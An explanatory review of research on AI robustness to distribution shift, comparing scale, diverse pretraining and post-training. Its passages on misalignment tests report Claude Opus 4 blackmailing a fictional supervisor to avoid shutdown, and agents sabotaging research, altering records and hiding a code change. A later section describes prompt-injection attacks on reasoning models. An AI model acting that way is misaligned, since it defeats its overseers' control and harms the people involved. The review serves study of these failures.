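# Where robustness to distribution shift comes from: scale, diverse pretraining or post-training

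## Distribution shift, worst-case robustness and the stages of training

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a machine-learning model's training data and the inputs it receives in testing or use. After a shift, a model may lose accuracy or stop behaving as its developers intended. Robustness is the degree to which a model avoids both problems. Some large models are much more robust than their predecessors, and researchers have three competing explanations for this: the size of the models, the breadth of the data in their first and longest stage of training, and the later training that shapes their behaviour.

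Using a medical imaging model at a new hospital can introduce a distribution shift. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes. The model correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% of images from another hospital. The task was the same, but hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan their slides. Earlier research on similar images pointed to staining as the main source of variation.

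A chat assistant can also undergo a distribution shift when people start to use it as an agent, a program that calls other software and takes actions towards a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a shift at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations with a user, without any tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. In Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* study, however, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor at a simulated company to prevent its own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues now think this happened largely because the safety training had gaps, and that where it gave no guidance, the model did what its earlier training text suggested an AI in such a story would do.

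Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), though the difference is one of degree. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a family of image models that learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP performs well on many kinds of picture, but it reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, does better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled the digits. They argue that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and relies instead on data so varied that every input will be "effectively in-distribution", an assumption that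 MNIST shows can easily fail. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training data, not on how odd the input looks to a person. If developers keep that data private, outsiders often cannot tell whether an input is OOD.

### Average accuracy, the worst case and trained behaviour

The most common measure of robustness is average accuracy under natural shift, which arises from ordinary variation in the data, such as lighting, place or the way people collected the images. Synthetic shift comes from altering the inputs on purpose, for example by adding noise or blur. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

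A new test set can introduce a natural shift even when its makers closely follow the procedure used for the original. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes such a test set, now known as ImageNetV2. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

A fall like that can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new inputs may be harder, as the ImageNetV2 pictures seem to be. Where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the test the same and changing the training set. Their model scored 49.6% at locating wheat heads in photographs from countries missing from its training data. When they mixed some pictures from the test countries into the training data, the score on those countries rose to 63.3%. The test photographs were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the 13.7-point gap.

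An average can also hide a group of inputs on which the model fails. Suppose that a group makes up 5% of the data and that a model handles it with 50% accuracy, against 97.4% for everything else. With p for the group's share of the inputs,

average accuracy = p × 50% + (1 − p) × 97.4%

When the group makes up 5% of the inputs (p = 0.05), average accuracy is 95%. If the group grows to half of the inputs, the average falls to 73.7%, even though the model has not changed. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is 50% in both cases. If a shift changes only the proportions of these groups, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy.

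Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land and water, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. A standard model trained on these images classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. A second model, trained to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Both models had fitted their training images almost perfectly, including the rare groups, so the weakness appeared only on new images. Koh and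 colleagues found a similar gap in text. They grouped comments by whether they were toxic and which demographic identities they mentioned, and their toxicity detector was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate in the worst group.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires naming the groups in advance. The alternative is to search for failures as an attacker would. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) append a short string of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, to an input and keep adjusting the string until the model errs or the attacker's computation budget runs out. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct inputs that the search turns into failures. If a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 emails correctly and an attack flips 27 of those 90, the attack success rate is 30%.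 The rate excludes the ten emails the filter already got wrong, because those errors show a lack of ability rather than fragility. Howe and colleagues found that the rate climbs smoothly as the attacker spends more computation, so a reported rate means little unless the budget is also stated.

Neither kind of accuracy measures whether a model keeps to behaviour its developers trained into it, since the blackmailing agent was no less capable than before. Researchers measure this by placing a model in scenarios unlike those in its training and recording the misalignment rate, the share of scenarios in which it takes the action its developers meant to rule out. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification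 or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Multiple choice suits small models, but it records only which action the model says it would take. The tests by Kutasov and colleagues are closer to real use because the model works through a fictional situation with tools and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

A low misalignment rate on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenario, but in July 2026 it described new simulations in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

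### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on the original test also tend to be more accurate on the shifted one, so a high score on the shifted test does not necessarily mean that a model is robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for model A.

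Their remedy is to ask how far a model exceeds the accuracy that its original score would predict. This excess is its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

Here f is the model, acc_original(f) and acc_shifted(f) are its accuracies on the two tests, and β maps original accuracy to the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any special steps to make them robust. They put both accuracies on a logit scale, which stretches the ends near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line to the points. This works because the two accuracies rise together among ordinary models.

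Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, compare CLIP with ordinary models at 75% accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) is about 63%. CLIP models lose about 6 points and end at 69%, so their effective robustness is ρ = 69 − 63 = 6 points. It would be 12 points if they lost no accuracy under the shift. A model on the baseline has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

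A model can have high effective robustness even when the intervention that produced it lowered accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues found that models with adversarial training (training on inputs found by searching for ones the current model gets wrong) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames. But among those of one common design, the training had also lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the intervention minus the shifted accuracy without it.

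Some of CLIP's 6 points may also reflect the choice of ImageNet as the "original" test. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers were trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP in its original form classifies ImageNet pictures without having trained on that dataset. As Radford and colleagues point out, such a model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, so its accuracy should fall less on other datasets.

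### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A language model learns to predict each next token in a vast and varied body of text, and a model like CLIP learns to match images to text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other sources.

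Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions with more of the general data. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, also count changing the learning-rate schedule and extending the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and extending its context took another 50 or 100 billion. Developers have recently begun to include documents about desired behaviour in this stage. For example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use texts that discuss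 the specification a model should follow. Pretraining and midtraining produce a base model, which continues text and has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. In Olmo 3's variant of this sequence, SFT is followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, where some of the rewards are for answers that a program can check. Post-training can also include adversarial training.

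Post-training accounts for less than 1% of the training tokens in two open models, the smaller Olmo 3 model and SmolLM3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training for the Olmo model. For SmolLM3, the counts are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. Post-training takes up a larger share of the working time. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and midtraining their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 on post-training, partly because they ran each post-training step several times with different settings.

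Token counts do not clearly separate the stages of training, though. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an SFT run of 100 billion tokens, as many as Olmo 3 had in midtraining proper, and Olmo 3's midtraining data already contained instructions and written-out reasoning. In the same work, base-model test results improved with midtraining but did not track results after post-training closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe, which is a reason for caution in crediting any single stage.

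### Three explanations and the attribution problem

On the scale view, models with more parameters are more robust because they learn features that hold more generally. On the diversity view, a model is robust because its pretraining data was so broad that few inputs are wholly unlike anything in it. On the post-training view, pretraining supplies abilities, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a model behave reliably in unfamiliar situations.

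Few researchers attribute robustness to scale, diverse pretraining or post-training alone. Tice and colleagues argue that much alignment research wrongly assumes pretraining yields "a relatively neutral substrate" for later stages to shape, but they offer better pretraining data as a complement to post-training. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on the later stages, credit training on documents, SFT and reinforcement learning. Howe and colleagues find that size alone does not guarantee robustness to attack, but that larger models need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The work on CLIP concerns average accuracy, while much of the work on post-training concerns behaviour, so a claim about one need not contradict a claim about the other.

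It is harder to tell which factor makes a model robust, because the largest models also tend to have the broadest data and the most post-training. When a new model performs well under a shift that its predecessor failed on, all three views predict the result, so the comparison favours none of them. A fair test varies one of the three factors and holds the other two fixed.

Comparisons between released models rarely meet that standard, and they can give opposite results. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in mathematics problems in several languages and measures how much accuracy drops. The drop grew with size among Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, but was smaller for the larger of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. A rule about size based on either family alone would therefore be wrong for the other. *MGSM-Pro* suggests that how the developers trained each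 family is a more likely cause.

Howe and colleagues tested two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and Pythia gives the clearer comparison between sizes. Its ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, so differences between them can be attributed to size. Qwen2.5 performs far better, but its 18 trillion training tokens are unreleased and its models went through several stages of post-training. Howe and colleagues found a smaller difference between large and small models in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. They attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes. They suspect that its pretraining data, much of it the output of larger models, also played a part, but this cannot be confirmed without access to the data.

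Tice and colleagues vary the pretraining data instead. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the pretraining text about AI. One was trained on an ordinary mix of text, and another on the same mix with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary mix plus about 1% synthetic documents, which were about AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. All four then went through identical post-training.

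One way to isolate the effect of post-training is to compare the same model at successive stages of training, which keeps size and earlier training the same. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) does this for robustness to text split into tokens in an unusual way. The base models could not produce coherent text from such input. The post-trained versions did much better, and much of the improvement came with SFT. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because a base model needs a question-and-answer template to respond to an instruction at all.

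Some studies consider more explanations than scale, diverse pretraining and post-training. Fang and colleagues list five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness, including the size of the training set, its variety and the use of captions, and they had to build a new dataset to separate their effects. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) examine a factor that is not part of any of the three views, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. They trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. On their tests of misspellings and odd characters, the choice of tokenizer mattered more than the number of parameters.

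*TokSuite* also shows that researchers may have to choose which factors to hold fixed. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, but tokenizers pack different amounts of text into a token, so one model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and another on about 471. Equalizing the text would have made the number of training steps unequal, which Altıntaş and colleagues judged to be worse. Similarly, a larger model uses more computation on the same data, so an experiment that varies model size cannot hold both data and computation fixed. Factors can also interact. If large models gain more from adversarial training than small ones, an experiment at one size measures the effect only at that size.

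Controlled experiments are expensive, too. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, at $2 an hour per processor, so four versions that differed in one respect would cost about $11 million. Most researchers therefore use smaller models. The *TokSuite* models have about a billion parameters, and those of Liu and colleagues have between 70 million and a billion. Researchers studying the largest models usually have to extrapolate from experiments like these or compare finished products that differ in many ways at once.

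## The case for scale

The simplest argument for scale is that larger models usually make fewer mistakes on inputs like their training data, and models that make fewer mistakes on those inputs usually make fewer after a distribution shift too. If both patterns hold, developers can improve a model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by enlarging it, without knowing in advance what the shift will be.

### Accuracy on the line

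The second half has strong support in image classification. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to 78 standard classifiers, from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Across these models, accuracy on ImageNet accounts for almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² rounds to 1.00) and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in odd poses and cluttered scenes.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found the same pattern across more than 3,000 models and a wider range of tasks. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years than their training data. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, both much older methods, fell on the same line as modern neural networks.

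The line is straight only on the logit scale that Taori and colleagues use, where an accuracy a becomes

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

logit(acc_shifted) = m × logit(acc_original) + c

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer, which are 3 to 1 at 75% accuracy and 9 to 1 at 90%. If the slope m is 1, the shift divides these odds by the same number for every model. The usual fall from 75% on ImageNet to about 63% on ImageNetV2 lowers the odds from 3 to about 1.7. The odds for a model with 90% accuracy would then fall from 9 to about 5.1, or 84% accuracy, so it would lose 6 points while the 75% model loses 12. The fitted slope need not be exactly 1, but the example shows how a more accurate model can lose fewer points even if it responds to the shift in the same way as other models. Miller and colleagues use the probit, a very similar transformation based on the normal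 distribution.

Enlarging a model moves it along this line, not above it. Miller and colleagues varied the size of their CIFAR-10 models, the length of training and the number of training images, using random subsets of 1% to 80%. Accuracy changed a great deal, but the models stayed on the line. Taori and colleagues got the same result on ImageNet when they kept as little as 1/32 of the images in each class, and when they reduced the number of classes to 125. They caution that all these subsets were smaller than the full ImageNet, so more data might start to help only when ordinary accuracy is almost saturated.

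Larger models therefore show no more effective robustness than smaller ones in these experiments, but they are still more accurate after the shift. A hospital choosing a tumour classifier should care mostly about that accuracy, since it wants the fewest errors on its own slides. Effective robustness matters for judging whether large models generalise differently from small ones, and here they do not seem to.

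Language models show a similar pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss of over 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, on general text with their loss on nine question-answering and reasoning tests. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct text. The two losses followed a smooth curve. Models of different depths and widths lay on the same curve, but changing the pretraining text moved them to another. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests, whatever their sizes. Scale still helps because a larger model can reach a lower loss.

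The line also has exceptions. On the tumour images from *WILDS*, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that enlarging standard classifiers made no difference on this dataset. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise them, can make the correlation negative, so that whatever raises ordinary accuracy may lower accuracy after the shift. The argument from the line is therefore only as strong as the correlation for the shift in question, which a developer may not be able to check before deployment.

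### Direct tests of size

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Djolonga, Yung and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a common image network, with a version that was deeper and three times as wide. They pretrained both on the same images for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The larger network made 5–20% fewer errors on most shifted tests. These reductions are relative, so a 20% reduction would lower an error rate from 50% to 40%.

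More data and longer training had a larger effect. When Djolonga and colleagues went from 1 million pretraining images to 13 million and trained for ten times as many steps, the large network's errors fell by 20–30%. Its advantage over the smaller network generally grew with the amount of data, but when trained too long on only part of the images, it could do worse than the smaller one, probably because it overfitted.

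Early results for language models were less favourable to size. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested 13 models on seven datasets split by genre, topic or source. When judging whether unfamiliar sentences had similar meanings, an LSTM, an older kind of language network, lost over 35% of its performance, while RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, improved slightly. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data was no smaller for large versions of BERT and ALBERT, two other pretrained transformers, than for small versions. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and one of the biggest differences between them was that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data.

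These results count against the idea that size narrows the gap, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that accuracy under shift rises with ordinary accuracy if the gap stays constant. The models were also tiny by present standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters.

A longer series of sizes comes from research on search. A dense retrieval model converts queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the query's. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters on web searches and tested them on datasets from other domains, such as medicine and news. Loss on the unfamiliar data followed a power law:

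L(N) = (M / N)^μ + δ

N is the number of parameters, M and μ are fitted constants, and δ is the loss that remains however large the model gets. Each doubling of N cuts the part of the loss above δ by the same proportion. The law fitted well in English and Chinese, and an equation of the same form described the effect of more fine-tuning examples.

This supports the scale view, with a qualification. Increasing model size improved performance more slowly on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, whereas extra examples helped more on unfamiliar data. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues estimate that improving both the ordinary performance and the robustness of a 7-billion-parameter retrieval model by 10% would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. That is far larger than any model they used to fit the law.

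Some of the best recent evidence that larger models are more robust comes from tests on text split into tokens in an unusual way. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, so models rarely see the alternatives in training. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) randomly split prompts in 27 languages into tokens and measured how much performance fell relative to the normal split. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on MLQA (questions about a passage) and MGSM (mathematics problems).

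| Test | Measure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | Score with normal tokens | 47.6 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| MLQA | Relative loss with random tokens | 14.65% | 12.00% | 10.84% |
| MGSM | Score with normal tokens | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| MGSM | Relative loss with random tokens | 21.09% | 19.95% | 16.21% |

The MGSM result is stronger evidence because scores with normal tokens barely changed with size, so higher ordinary accuracy cannot explain why the loss shrank. Two multiple-choice tests showed the same pattern between 8 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest model followed instructions too poorly on those tests for its results to be informative. Ghosh and Jyothi see diminishing returns, with most of the improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters. That is true of the loss on MLQA, but on MGSM the loss fell more above 8 billion.

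The effect of size is still small compared with the difference between model families. Across six tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its performance with random tokens and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, though the two are about the same size. Three sizes of one family are also few points from which to judge a trend, and Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate size from other differences in training.

Ordinary changes in what people ask can also hurt a model's performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a public collection of a million prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned base models on prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test, and GPT-4o judged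 which of the two gave the better answer.

The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average. A model can lose often by giving answers that are only slightly worse, so this figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy. The results also depended heavily on the type of shift. The mismatched models lost about 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the test prompts came from a later period, but lost about 88% and won 1–2% when the prompts came from different users or places. The design made the comparison over time easier for them, because their opponent's training prompts came from the earlier months as well as the later ones.

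Doubling the model's size did not reduce its losses. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters lost 45% of comparisons over time, 89% across user groups and 88% across places, while the version with 7 billion lost 44%, 88% and 88%. Matching data therefore helped the larger model about as much as the smaller one. Each model faced an opponent of its own size, however, so the larger model may still have given better answers in absolute terms. All three base models date from 2024 and are small, so the result applies most directly to specialised models of that size, such as those for customer service, and less to the largest general assistants.

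### Why smoothness requires size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a more general reason to expect size to matter. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, they proved that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit noisy data very closely and respond smoothly to small changes in its input.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

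holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It caps how sharply the output can change. If L is 1, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. If L is 10, the same move could change the output by 1, which is enough to turn a "no" (0) into a "yes" (1). A small Lipschitz constant therefore protects a model against attacks that alter an image too slightly for a person to notice.

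Suppose that a model has p parameters and n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and that the labels contain some random noise with variance σ². If the model's mean squared error on its training data is below σ² by at least ε, then with high probability

L ≥ (ε / σ) × √(nd / p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. An error below the noise level means that the model has memorised some of the randomness in the labels, as large networks often do.

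CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, including ε/σ, the bound on L is about 10 for a model with 1.5 million parameters and about 1 for a model with 150 million. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many parameters.

The proof rests on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value at almost every point. Such a function is very unlikely to match random labels, half of them +1 and half −1. For any one function chosen in advance, the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The number of meaningfully different functions a model can represent grows roughly as exp(p), where p is its number of parameters, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L²,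 which rearranges to the bound. The proof also requires that the parameters are not enormous and that the output varies smoothly with them.

Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that size is necessary for smoothness but not that it is sufficient, because it sets a minimum for L and no maximum. Bubeck and Sellke do show that about nd parameters are enough for some smooth function to fit the data, for example by placing a small bump at each training point, but training may find a much more jagged function. They also point out that size is not needed if developers stop training before the model fits the noise. Smoothness concerns small changes to an input, so the theorem does not directly cover a new hospital or a new group of users.

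Applying the bound to real data also requires guessing the data's effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and get a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. This is roughly compatible with earlier adversarial training experiments, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

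They suggest that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then trained to resist attack had between 100 million and 1 billion. They call this discussion "highly speculative", and the parameter count depends heavily on the data's effective dimension. They cite one estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that would require about 560 million parameters, which some networks of the time already had.

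More recent theory provides the missing upper bound, at least in a simplified setting. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses linear transformers, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models, on synthetic tasks. It bounds the harm from a worst-case shift, and one part of the bound is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the model's capacity, so quadrupling the capacity halves that part. Larger models therefore have a better guarantee in this setting, but the result depends on assumptions about how sensitivity changes with size, which real language models may not satisfy.

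### More computation per answer

Developers can also spend more computation on each answer without enlarging the model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and writing more steps uses more computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attack. They present longer reasoning as an alternative to larger models because, in their view, more pretraining computation had brought little or no robustness to attack without adversarial training.

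In one experiment, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore any text between two markers. An attacker wrote that text to try to make the models answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. In another experiment, the models looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, though neither model had adversarial training for these tasks.

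There are important exceptions. In some settings, a little extra reasoning initially made attacks more successful, perhaps because a model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack that gets a model to think less. Most importantly, longer reasoning did not reliably help with requests for harmful information, where the rules are ambiguous. An attacker could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules.

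Later work on open models found the same division. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and directly controlled the length of their reasoning. QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 35% of inserted instructions when limited to 100 reasoning tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions, so longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply a clear rule. Reasoning length made little difference for harmful requests.

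Longer reasoning can reduce robustness instead of improving it if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the forbidden content, and one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token carries a small risk q of revealing forbidden content, the risk over T tokens is 1 − (1 − q)^T. For q = 0.0001, that is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

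The benefit of extra computation may also depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust, for instance after adversarial training, and that differences in model size do not explain the pattern. On this account, reasoning helps a model apply what it learned from similar data but cannot easily make up for missing training.

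*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared how four open models handled harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on and off. On 70–97% of prompts, the model's usual response, whether refusal or compliance, stayed the same. Where it changed, no model improved on both kinds of request. Three became more willing to answer both, and the fourth refused more of both. A simple classifier could usually predict the final decision from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

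## The case for diverse pretraining

Making an ordinary ImageNet classifier larger moves it along the line that relates original and shifted accuracy. CLIP was well above that line. Its developers tested it on seven collections of naturally shifted images, including sketches, video frames and photographs of objects in odd poses. ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network, made five times as many mistakes on these images as on ImageNet's own. CLIP reduced the gap between original and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, so at best a 40-point drop would shrink to 10 points.

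On the diversity view, CLIP's robustness to distribution shift comes from the variety of its training images. A spurious correlation that holds throughout a single dataset is likely to fail somewhere among 400 million images from across the internet, so a model trained on all of them gains less from relying on it.

### Isolating the cause of CLIP's robustness

CLIP also differed from ordinary classifiers in how it learned. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. A contrastive loss trains the networks to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for the image and other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt best matches the image.

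Fang and colleagues therefore considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the choice of images (the training distribution), the use of language in training, the prompts, and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had already suggested that the number of images was not the cause, because classifiers trained on random subsets of a dataset stayed on the same line.

To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and real captions, but no suitable dataset existed. Many ImageNet photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The team used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that people had written for the photographs. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original text. For 94% of the images,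 the text includes the name of the labelled class.

They then trained one network to match these images to their captions, as CLIP does, and another of the same design to predict the labels. Both followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. If language made CLIP robust, the network trained on captions should have risen above the line. Starting with the original CLIP's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

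Training on real captions instead of labels even lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy, from 48.7% to 31.5%. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with "A photo of a" and the label, CLIP-style training reached 50.5%, so the extra words in real captions seem to have hurt accuracy.

Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which kept varied images and removed most of the language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, are robust. The researchers took a network trained on the photographs alone and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, which they labelled by searching the text for the names of ImageNet classes. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models scored low because 15 million images is a small training set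 for CLIP, but they had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

Prompts and the contrastive loss explained little of CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some containing random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect, because random guessing is equally accurate before and after a shift. Other contrastive methods applied to ImageNet pictures produced little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers collect varied images without paying people to label them.

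Later tests with more datasets gave similar results. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CLIP models trained on six large, varied datasets with models trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions. For every network design, the CLIP models were the most robust. The others typically lost more than half of their accuracy under shift. The paper also counted the distinct concepts that each model represents internally. Models trained on ImageNet-Captions also represented many concepts but were not robust, so representing many concepts does not seem to be enough for robustness.

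These experiments show that the choice of images matters, but they do not separate the effect of variety from other differences between datasets, such as how closely the images resemble those in the tests. This is a serious concern because, as Crabbé and colleagues mention, no model stands out as more robust than the rest when YFCC replaces ImageNet as the original test.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

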